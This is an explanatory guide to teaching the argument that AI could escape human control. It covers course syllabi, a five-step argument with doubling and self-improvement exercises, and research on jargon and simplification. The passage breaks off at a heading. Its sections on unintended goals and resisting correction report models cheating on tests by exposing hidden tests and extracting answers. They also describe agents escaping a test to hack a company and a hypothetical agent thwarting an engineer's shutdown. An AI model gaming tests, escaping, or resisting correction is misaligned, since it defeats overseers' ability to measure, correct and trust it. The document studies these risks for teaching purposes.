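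In the autumn of 2023, a philosophy teacher planned a course on AI safety for beginners that sensibly balanced background and argument. Because the students would arrive knowing nothing about AI, the first three weeks covered what it is and what current systems can do. The fourth week covered what was at stake, the fifth the risks, and the sixth how intelligence might lead to superintelligence. That left more than half the term for the argument and its difficulties. Week ten was devoted to the Singularity, as a topic in metaphysics and the theory of knowledge. At the end of the course, the teacher planned to recommend one of the large online courses in AI safety to students considering a career in it.

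Specialists' courses on existential risk sometimes cover other dangers before AI. *Are We Doomed?* (Holz and Evans, 2024), a University of Chicago course listed under astronomy, sociology and other subjects, opened with nuclear war and the Doomsday Clock. Nuclear war is a good starting point because students already accept that the weapons are real and can concentrate on the reasoning. In a short course, though, it would use up a session, and students might assume that an AI catastrophe, like a nuclear attack, requires someone to launch it deliberately.

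### Who teaches and what students read

The Kurzweil Library's *Rutgers plans online course on the Singularity* (March 2010) announced what it called the first accredited college course on the subject. Ted Goertzel, a sociologist at Rutgers University, taught it with his son Ben, who directed applied research at the Singularity Institute. Classes met online two evenings a week through the summer, with futurists and technologists as guests, and the textbook was Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, responded with a blog post that made fun of the "cabal" of guests and claimed to have it on good authority that the textbook made the course "unserious and unacademic".

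The joke is weak criticism, because a course can study an unacademic book academically, as historians do with propaganda. The stronger complaint is that one of the two teachers worked for an institute that promoted the idea, and that the idea's best-known advocate wrote the main text. The guests were less uniform than the joke suggests, since the economist Robin Hanson had argued publicly against a sudden intelligence explosion. But each guest had only one evening with the students, who read the main text all summer.

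James Marshall of Sarah Lawrence College turned Kurzweil's title into a question for his course "Is the Singularity Near?" A LessWrong post by lukeprog (2011), *College course on the Singularity*, drew attention to the course and noted that Marshall had studied under the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter, as Strickland recalled, had compared Kurzweil's ideas to a blend of very good food and "the craziest sort of dog excrement". We can't infer from Marshall's training how he taught, but the question mark was a simple improvement because it allows the answer no. He now teaches a year-long seminar on AI in general for first-year students. Sarah Lawrence College's *James Marshall* describes the seminar as covering "both the promise and the peril" of AI, along with the field's failures and setbacks, and no longer mentions the Singularity.

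Sceptical teachers can prejudge the matter too. In the Toronto seminar, which a computer scientist and a humanist teach together, the week on transhumanism (the movement to enhance human beings through technology) has the subheading "Silicon Valley's Techno-Cults". This is as unfair to the advocates as "Explained and Promoted" is to the sceptics. Virginia Tech's description states as fact that neural networks come nowhere near "true machine intelligence", a question the course ought to leave open. At Yale, Candon and colleagues set out to instil a "healthy skepticism" and taught students how easy it is to overestimate AI. That was useful against company advertising but is less useful against underestimating AI, and anyone who left the class in 2024 with a low opinion of AI has had a good deal to revise since.

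Popular texts about the Singularity are still on reading lists. In a 2026 AI policy course, the session *The Singularity and The Future* gives students two texts to browse, Tim Urban's cartoon-filled essay on superintelligence from the blog Wait But Why and the scenario *AI 2027*. The required reading is a 2025 paper arguing that researchers should stop treating general AI as their guiding goal. The paper is the right text to require because it needs closer reading, but it disputes what researchers should aim at and doesn't answer Urban's case. Danaylov (2026) runs *Singularity Summer*, a public series of eight online sessions for €100, in which an expert explains machine learning in July and Danaylov criticises the Singularity as a story in August.

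A single lecturer is better for an argument that runs in steps, while guests are worth having where students need to hear a position defended by someone who holds it. Yale used a single lecturer so that each topic could build on the one before. Texas had a different speaker each week, which students liked, and 22% of those who said what they had found most useful mentioned the variety or the broad overview. But each guest chose the reading for their own lecture, and 51% of those surveyed found the readings difficult, compared with 30% for the lectures. The university later had staff from outside computer science review the reading list and replaced several journal articles with blogs and news stories.

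### Discussion and distress

The Alberta team noticed that the twenty minutes of discussion at the end of each lecture were often the part people watched most. The Texas course had five to ten minutes of questions, and students asked for more interaction. Yale set aside Fridays for discussion in groups of up to fifteen. Written work was due on Thursday, so the staff could read what students thought and plan the discussion around it. One group consisted mainly of business students, and Candon and colleagues found that discussions went much better when the backgrounds were mixed. A course with students from every field can have this mix in each group if the teacher assigns the groups.

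Discussion also depends on students doing the reading. David Evans (2025) keeps the reading for his class on AI and humanity fairly short and expects students to think hard about it. At Toronto, students bring a printed sheet to class with two sentences copied from the text, one that states the thesis and one worth arguing about. They explain each choice and add a question. The sheet takes a student half an hour to prepare, and the teacher can start discussion from any of the thirty questions. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* describes a similar arrangement for an ungraded online course, in which participants read for eight weeks and go over exercises as a group with a facilitator.

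Some students will be frightened. Jon Nichols, who taught English and humanities at a small American university, taught a semester on transhumanism to final-year students, using Kurzweil as the text and encouraging them to disagree with it. *Transhumanism Goes Back To Campus* (Nichols, 2015) quotes one of them, a future school social worker, who said she often left class "having an existential crisis". Another had gone from picturing the friendly robots of *Star Wars* to picturing Ultron, the murderous robot in the *Avengers* films, and a third concluded that we are going to have devices that are "autonomous and self-aware". Nichols picked out these few remarks, and one student said she felt hopeful. Still, the second student seems to have learned to be afraid without learning why, since his picture of AI still came from a film.

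### Grading without rewarding a conclusion

A course that aims for understanding and calibrated judgement can't grade students on what they end up believing. Virginia Tech asks students to "articulate and defend" positions on whether superintelligence is desirable, which rewards argument on any side. At George Mason, students discuss a topic in a panel and then write a page or two on what they thought before, what they think now and why their view changed, if it did. Students may invent a change of heart to please the teacher, so the teacher should make clear that explaining why they still hold their original view can earn full marks.

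Yale has a stricter version of the same exercise. In the first assignment, students predicted when certain things would happen, such as an AI system writing a top-ten song or a major American city replacing all its taxis with driverless cars. In the last assignment, they got their predictions back and could revise them, but they had to cite something that had changed their minds for each change. Most students became more optimistic about some predictions and more pessimistic about others. One would hope to see this from people weighing each question separately, though it doesn't show that their new predictions were better.

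At Texas, the teachers wanted every student to earn an A, and graded on attendance, quizzes and completed reflections. At the end of the course, they asked participants to rate their knowledge before the course and after it on a five-point scale. The ratings rose on all ten questions, by between 0.97 and 1.37 points, including a rise of 1.03 on telling AI science from science fiction. About 150 of the 788 people who had signed up answered, and most were students for whom the survey counted toward their grade. People who have just spent fourteen weeks on a course are also unlikely to report that they learned nothing, so these ratings are better evidence of satisfaction than of knowledge.

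Written work is harder to trust now that students can have a chatbot write it. Taciuch forbids unapproved chatbot use but refuses to run detection software because he considers it unreliable. Toronto combines a book review with an oral examination. Speaking also suits a course on AI risk because graduates will mostly use what they learned in conversation.

### A syllabus in six sessions

The following course is for any adult who can read a newspaper article. It has six ninety-minute sessions, held two weeks apart to leave time for reading. Torres (2026), in *AI Basics for the Curious*, used this timetable for a non-technical course at a lifelong-learning institute in California. One teacher takes every session, with two guests, and discussion groups have at most fifteen people from different fields.

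| Session | Subject | Before class | In class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AI systems do now and how they learn | Anonymous questions on the sign-up form | Train a small neural network on screen, then write five dated predictions |
| 2 | The meanings of "Singularity" and the argument for an intelligence explosion | The opening pages of Good's 1965 paper | Set out the argument as numbered steps and mark the weakest |
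| 3 | Misuse, loss of control and existential risk | A news report on the OpenAI agents that broke into another company | Question a guest who thinks the danger is serious |
| 4 | The case against | Zador and LeCun's short essay *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) | Question a guest who thinks the danger is remote or confused |
| 5 | Stories and forecasts | A chapter of Kurzweil, or *AI 2027* | Sort its claims into accepted facts, disputed views and guesses |
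| 6 | What people could do about it | The student's own predictions from session 1 | Revise the predictions and discuss policies, followed by short oral examinations |

Only the first session covers the technology. At Yale, students used a free web page to alter a small network and watch what it learned, without programming. Half an hour of this is enough to correct the belief that someone has written every rule an AI follows. The Texas course spent its first eight lectures on foundations and applications, but its students had come to learn about AI in general. Students have to make their predictions in this first session, before the teacher has said what she thinks.

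The argument comes second, while everyone is still attending. The teacher gives out a single definition of each term, which is harder than it sounds, as the Alberta paper shows. Good's opening pages are short and clear, and they are hard to dismiss as scaremongering because he wanted the ultraintelligent machine built. Students who find the weak step in the argument themselves are also less likely to feel that someone is selling them something.

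Both guest sessions follow the format of David Pearce's session at Alberta. Students watch ten minutes of video at home, and the guest then answers their questions for about an hour over a video link, so there is no airfare to pay. The guests get equal time here because each has a whole case to defend, though equal time is not always fair. Students write a question for each guest on a Toronto-style sheet. The third session is also the most likely to upset people, so the teacher should keep the last ten minutes free of new material and stay behind afterwards.

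Kurzweil comes fifth because by then the students can argue with his claims. George Mason's students started reading him in the second week and continued for most of the term. The sorting exercise answers a reader's criticism of the 2023 philosophy course, whose required readings came almost entirely from one side. The reader wanted students to be able to distinguish three kinds of claim: those nearly everyone accepts, those the teacher firmly believes but her colleagues think crazy, and those that are her best guess. The teacher should sort her own statements the same way, including the ones from the first session. A class that prefers fiction could read Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question", which Toronto assigns. In it, computers design their own more capable successors, as in Good's argument, although each generation takes a million years or more.

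The sheets count for 30% of the grade, a two-page explanation of the argument written for a relative for 20%, the revised predictions for 20% and a ten-minute oral examination for 30%. The idea for the explanation comes from Yale, where students had to explain one idea on video to a child, a friend, a parent and a grandparent. In the oral examination, the student first states the case for the side she rejects, well enough to satisfy the guest who holds that view. She then says what she thinks, and the examiner marks her reasons.

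## Explaining the argument one step at a time

The case that AI could end human control of the future is a chain of five claims, and a listener can accept or reject each one separately:

1. AI can exceed human ability.
2. AI can speed up AI research.
3. The speed-up can sustain itself.
4. A capable system may have goals that nobody intended.
5. Such a system would resist correction and could prevail.

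Claims 2 and 3 together imply an intelligence explosion. The danger depends mainly on the other three claims, so someone who thinks AI will improve gradually has reason to expect more time to prepare, but gradual improvement alone is not a reason to feel safe.

A listener who finds every claim plausible may still reasonably doubt the conclusion. If she gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. If she gives each one 50%, it is 3%. Neither figure is her chance of a catastrophe from AI, because misuse or slower routes could lead to one even if some of the claims are false.

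### AI can exceed human ability

Machines can exceed human ability, and on some tests they already do. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzles. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed about half as many actions per level as human players. That score depended on a special layer of software around the model, which rival developers could not use, and Astra scored 62.7% with the test's neutral software. The foundation that runs the test says that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules.

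Real jobs are less tidy, and a doubter can point to much lower scores on tasks that resemble them. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports that every model scored zero in law (*En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*). These scores are a good answer to anyone who thinks AI can already do everything. But the tasks came from start-ups that sell training data to AI developers and so benefit from finding work that AI can't yet do.

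AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and useless at others. The argument depends on AI eventually closing the important gaps, by whatever method. People often misunderstand this first claim to mean that AI is already better than us at everything, or that it will have to think as we do.

### The doubling exercise

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster rate at a doubling every four months.

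Suppose that in February 2025 the best AI system can complete one-hour tasks. How long a task will the best system complete in February 2027? The audience should write down a guess before calculating. If the task length doubles every four months, it doubles six times in 24 months, to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and finally 64 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles about three and a half times, to about 11 hours. A seemingly small difference in doubling time changes the two-year result from less than two working days to more than a working week and a half.

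Most people's guesses will be too low. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that psychologists have documented this mistake since the 1970s, even among people with advanced education in mathematics. In March 2020, American coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. That month, for *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 46%.

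In another of their experiments, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Some first had to write down four intermediate estimates, three days apart. This group's final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the final number.

The wording of the question matters too. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, described an imaginary outbreak of 974 cases to 459 Swiss students. When told that cases grew by 26% a day, the median student expected 15,000 after 30 days. When told that cases doubled every three days, which is practically the same rate, the median student expected 256,000. The correct answer is about a million. Other students were asked how long the outbreak would take to reach a million cases, and their median answer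 was exactly right. Knowing that people tend to underestimate such growth did not stop students from underestimating it.

A teacher should therefore give a doubling time instead of a percentage and have people write down every doubling. The teacher should also reverse the question and ask when AI will complete a task that takes a person a 40-hour week. Starting from one hour in February 2025, that takes a little over five doublings. AI would get there in November 2026 if the doubling time is four months, and in March 2028 if it is seven.

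These experiments were about a virus whose doubling time participants could take as given, but people disagree about the doubling time for AI. The arithmetic shows what follows if a trend continues, not whether it will continue. Explaining the growth can also change people's political views. In two of the experiments by Lammers and colleagues, people who got help understanding it became more supportive of restrictions. A teacher who shows only the four-month column is therefore steering the class, even though every number in it is correct.

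### Checking the exercise against later measurements

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives METR's figure for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, as 40 minutes, so an hour is a fair starting point for February 2025. The table compares the exercise with two later estimates that Lee reports.

| Model | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months | METR's estimate |
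|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.8 hours | 1.8 hours | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 8 hours | 3.3 hours | about 12 hours |

Both estimates fit the faster rate better, but they are rough. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving METR without an upper limit. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set in January 2026. An earlier figure for GPT-5 was two hours and 17 minutes, about halfway between the two columns.

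Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. At the four-month doubling rate, the exercise reaches 16 hours in June 2026, so those tasks can't show whether 64 hours is the right answer for February 2027. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

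A listener needs to know that the hours measure how long a skilled person takes, and that AI agents usually finish several times faster. The person is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. Agents fail half of their attempts at tasks of that length, and the failures are spread unevenly across tasks. Of the tasks that take a person roughly 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

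METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the length of task AI can complete differs greatly from one to another. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks leave out most of what makes work hard, such as dealing with other people and facing the consequences of mistakes, and that METR timed too few people, mostly from its own network. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data on real research work inside OpenAI, where the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

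Naam's objection is stronger because it concerns the work claim 2 is about. But his data cover a few months and mostly one company, and he notes that Anthropic has not released comparable figures.

### AI can speed up AI research

Developing an AI system involves writing programs, running experiments and deciding what to try next. AI can already do some of this work, which speeds up research. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

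The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain.

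This 80% is AI's share of the increase in research speed, but it is easy to misquote as AI's share of the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, but people who hear that "AI is building itself" imagine a laboratory with no researchers. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

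Staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if staff do program 12 times as fast, the company may not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose a project takes five weeks of programming and five weeks of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, the project still takes almost five and a half weeks, which is less than twice as fast as before.

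The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's judgement on trust.

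METR gives two other reasons the acceleration could look larger than it is. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR estimates that the overall speed-up is a factor of 1.3 to 3. Claim 2 holds even at the bottom of that range, since a factor of 1.3 is still a speed-up.

### A toy model of self-improvement

The third claim is that AI research can keep accelerating because each generation of AI makes the next one come sooner. An audience can work out on paper when this happens.

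Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. Each new generation uses up half of the time left before month 24, so all of them, however many there are, fit within 24 months. If each generation takes nine-tenths as long as the last, the limit is 120 months. The general rule is

total time = 12 ÷ (1 − r),

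where r is the length of each generation as a fraction of the one before, and r is less than 1. If r equals 1, a new generation arrives every year for ever. If r is greater than 1, each generation takes longer than the last and there is no explosion.

The difference between a half and nine-tenths matters more than the two limits suggest. After five generations, the first version has reached month 23, and its sixth generation will take only 11 days. The second has reached month 49, and its sixth will take seven months. People living through the second version would have time to notice what was happening and argue about it.

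The model leaves out how much better each generation is. If each improvement is half the size of the last, even infinitely many generations add up to only twice the first improvement. The model also assumes that a generation has no minimum time. If training and testing a new system always take at least a month, the first version settles at one generation a month after 22.5 months, which is very fast but not an explosion. Finally, the model keeps r fixed, though r depends on the supply of chips, data, researchers and good ideas, all of which can change.

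### Whether the real loop sustains itself

Better AI raises r by making research more productive, but r falls as the easy discoveries run out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate which effect is stronger. They use the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to existing technology, the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when technology improves by 1% and the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. If the elasticity is below 1, growth slows and fizzles out. At exactly 1, growth stays steady, and above 1 it keeps accelerating on its own.

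Cunningham and colleagues start from the estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, meaning that developers need a third as much computing to reach the same ability. They also assume that research effort has had to triple every year to keep this up. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. If companies stopped adding people and chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort on their own, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point raises research effort by around 9%, so seven points would not even double it.

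On this estimate, AI speeds up research, but the acceleration would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues are very unsure of their inputs, and they think the 9% has been rising.

METR's report, published seven weeks later, does not overturn this estimate. A big one-off improvement in tools could double the pace of research without causing any further acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, or can start feeding on itself before anyone notices an acceleration. A year of fast progress therefore can't settle the question for either side.

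METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi extrapolates from the same report to AI that fully improves itself in less than a year, and calls the extrapolation naive.

The main objection to claim 3 is that AI may speed up only part of the work. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, even a perfect AI programmer can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which end when the part that AI can't improve limits further progress. They also consider the possibility that AI will accelerate only tasks like optimising software, where a computer can check the answer, and have much less effect on the rest of the economy. For example, an AI system could become superhuman at designing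 AI and still be poor at law.

I. J. Good made the most common mistake at this step when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, "Positive feedback does not imply runaway growth." An explosion does not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### A capable system may have goals that nobody intended

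Developers train an AI system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, rather than by writing down its goals one by one. If unintended behaviour also scores well, training will encourage that too. A "goal" here means whatever a system's behaviour reliably works towards, and it need not involve a wish or a feeling.

AI systems already do this on tests. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the task. On one task, the model's trial submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Tamindir reports that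 in GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one rule in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

None of this requires malice or consciousness. If training has rewarded high scores and finding a hidden answer raises the score, we should expect the system to look for it. The only kind of self-awareness that matters here is the kind Transpolitica describes, a system's ability to examine and improve its own code, which could make it more capable and so more dangerous.

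Sceptics can reply that cheating on a test doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal of its own. METR itself says that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, and developers can train against cheating once they find it. The reply is strong because claim 4 requires an unintended goal that persists across many situations and survives attempts to remove it. But developers can only penalise the cheating they detect, so further training may also reward whatever they miss. The main disagreement is over whether such training makes a model honest or only teaches it to avoid getting caught, and counting broken rules can't resolve that.

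The worry is about a system that works very well towards the wrong goal, but listeners also tend to imagine a malfunction, like a program that crashes.

### Such a system would resist correction and could prevail

Suppose an AI agent's score depends on how many orders it fills by Friday, and on Wednesday an engineer decides to stop it and change how it works. If she succeeds, the agent will fill fewer orders. An agent that is good at finding high-scoring plans will therefore tend to find plans in which she fails, unless its training has also given enough weight to letting her succeed. It doesn't have to fear death or resent the engineer. The same reasoning applies to most other goals, because an agent can do little towards a goal once it has been switched off or given a different one.

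There is less evidence that AI agents would resist correction. The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company's systems had escaped a controlled test, but that alone does not show resistance. To count as resistance, agents would have to keep going, or hide what they were doing, after someone had tried to stop them.

"Could prevail" is a larger claim still. To prevail, a system would need computing power, money or other means of acting in the world, and it would have to keep them while people, probably helped by other AI systems, tried to take them away. Great intelligence might or might not be enough, since clever people often lose to less clever people who are better armed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low. METR also thought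 it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The speed-up in claim 3 makes the problem in claim 5 worse. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when each model arrives sooner than the last, developers have less time to verify that it is safe before it starts helping to build the next one. Engineers might find and remove an unintended goal if a new generation arrived every year, but if one arrived every 11 days, they would have to rely on AI systems to do the checking, including systems that might have the same fault.

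The objection "We could just switch it off" is partly right. Switching off an AI system works if people know that something is wrong, know where the system is running and are willing to lose what it does for them. A speaker should take the suggestion seriously and ask the audience which of these conditions might fail.

### A ten-minute explanation

A ten-minute talk has room for about 1,300 words, so each claim gets one piece of evidence and one doubt. Rodriguez finds "twice as fast" hard to picture, so she uses examples of what AI could do at different times. In late 2023, she writes, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo. By late 2025, according to Anthropic, it could work alone for more than 30 hours. A year after that, AI helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Nobody can say whether the last change is as big as the first, so a speaker who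 borrows this example should call it an illustration.

The speaker should read out the doubts in the right-hand column as well as the claims. Otherwise listeners will think they have to accept the whole argument or none of it.

| Minutes | What to say | Where a listener may reasonably stop agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The argument has five claims. You can reject one and keep others. An AI system doesn't need to be conscious or hate anybody for any of them to be true. | Nowhere yet |
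| 1–3 | AI can exceed human ability. Start with a one-hour task in February 2025 and double it aloud every four months: after two years it is 64 hours. At seven months a doubling, it is 11. | "Those are tidy software tasks, and it fails half of them. Real work is different, and the trend may not last." |
| 3–4 | AI can speed up AI research. Independent reviewers found one company improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and thought AI was the main reason. | "The company removed most of the key evidence, and the tests may exaggerate the gain." |
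| 4–6 | The speed-up can sustain itself. If the first generation takes a year and each one after it half as long, they all fit into two years. If each takes longer than the last, there is no explosion. | "Discoveries get harder, and experiments take time. One estimate says that the loop is still too weak." A listener who stops here can rejoin at the next claim. |
| 6–7½ | A capable system may have goals that nobody intended. Training rewards what scores well, and models have cheated on tests to get a better score. | "Cheating on a test isn't a lasting goal, and developers may learn to prevent it." |
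| 7½–9 | It would resist correction and could prevail. Being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal, and a very capable system might find ways to avoid it. | "We can train it to accept correction. Even if we can't, being clever doesn't give it power over everyone else." |
| 9–10 | Ask everyone to write down the claim they doubt most and what evidence would change their minds. Then take questions, starting with the claim that most people chose. | Wherever they wrote down |

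## Simplifying without misleading

A speaker with ten minutes has to leave out most of the argument and decide which terms to drop, which qualifications to keep, which comparison to use and which number to give. Some of these choices make the argument clearer without making it less accurate, although people often describe simplifying as a trade-off between the two. For example, "AI that helps to build better AI" is easier to understand than "recursive self-improvement" and loses nothing a beginner needs, but changing "could" to "will" makes a sentence no easier and claims something nobody knows.

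### Which terms to drop

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues gave 650 American adults paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Some people read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read plain versions. On a seven-point scale of how easy the reading felt, the jargon group averaged 4.57 and the plain group 5.27. People who found the reading harder also argued with it more and saw more risk in the technology.

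Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) reports that jargon left readers less interested in science and less likely to think they were good at it. Half of the participants could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term, but this neither made the reading feel easier nor prevented those effects. Definitions may still be useful. The researchers measured how hard the reading felt, not what people understood, and a pop-up box is different from a speaker who explains a word aloud and then uses it five times.

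The finding about risk implies that a talk warning about AI may make AI seem more dangerous just because the talk is full of jargon and hard to follow. The speaker may then mistake her listeners' unease for understanding.

Plain wording can also leave out information readers need. One sentence in the jargon version read, "This system works because of AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction." The plain version credited "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky". This is much clearer, but it no longer says that the robot uses AI, which a patient deciding whether to trust it might want to know.

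Experts often fail to notice their own jargon. *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public* attributes this to the "curse of knowledge", which makes people forget that they once didn't know something. The simplest remedy is to have someone outside the field underline every word they wouldn't use. *From complexity to clarity* cites research in which people rated scientists as more intelligent when they wrote with simple words, which may reassure speakers who worry that plain words will make them look less expert.

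Jargon does less harm when people badly want the information. *Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) tested messages on flood risk, emergency policy and COVID-19 with 393 people in the spring of 2020. Jargon made the flood risk and emergency policy messages feel harder to read but made no difference for COVID-19. So an alarmed audience may put up with more technical language about AI than a bored one, although the experiment did not cover AI.

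A term is worth keeping if the audience will meet it again, as they will with "alignment", which appears in the news. A speaker can drop "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals call for some of the same means, and say instead that almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches you off.

### Words that make AI sound human

Some critics object to sentences like "the AI decided to cheat" because such wording may lead people to imagine a human-like mind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of human-like wording on 815 American readers. Most read one of two versions of an article about language models or recommendation systems. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".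 Readers answered questions before and afterwards about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on all but one measure, where it was inconclusive.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their answers about losing control of AI, a central part of the argument, did not clearly change. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. The questions about testing also differed before and after, while the question about society stayed the same, so the change in opinion about society is the better evidence.

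A message devoted entirely to presenting AI as human-like can affect what people believe about it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had capacities such as intentions and memory. The first experiment had 470 participants, and a second with 604 gave the same result.

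The two studies are compatible, because Hou and colleagues changed the wording but not the content, while Chen and colleagues changed the video's explanation of what a language model is. A speaker therefore needn't apologise for saying that a chess program "wants" to win, as long as she has already explained what a goal means here, and she should worry more about telling a story in which the machine becomes conscious.

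### Easy explanations and overconfidence

Plain language has its own drawback, which researchers call the easiness effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which non-experts read arguments about medical questions, either full of technical terms or written in familiar words. Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgement and had less desire to consult an expert.

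Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, looked for the same effect in animated videos. In their study, 179 university students from outside psychology watched four videos, each about two minutes long, on psychological studies. Some heard plain-language summaries and others heard the original scientific abstracts. Students who heard the plain-language summaries found the videos more credible and felt better able to judge whether the studies were right, but they were not significantly more willing to make a decision without more information.

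Some of the students watched a four-and-a-half-minute film before the other videos that explained the easiness effect and how to counteract it, but it made no difference. The experiment did not test whether the students' judgements were correct, so some of their added confidence may have been justified.

The argument about AI is especially prone to this problem because it is much easier to follow than to check. Most people can quickly grasp how training might produce an unintended goal, but specialists can't settle whether it produces lasting ones. In one earlier study that Salzmann and colleagues review, easy wording had its effect only when the claims matched what readers already believed. If the same holds here, a clear talk about extinction will make worried people more certain and have little effect on doubters.

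Since a warning about overconfidence didn't help, it may work better to let listeners discover the limits of what they know. After the explanation, the speaker could ask, "How would you find out whether an AI system had a goal its makers didn't intend?" Most people will start to answer and then find they can't. Several questions of this kind would also give listeners reason to doubt the "unquestionably" in I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion.

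### Which qualifications to keep, and which number to give

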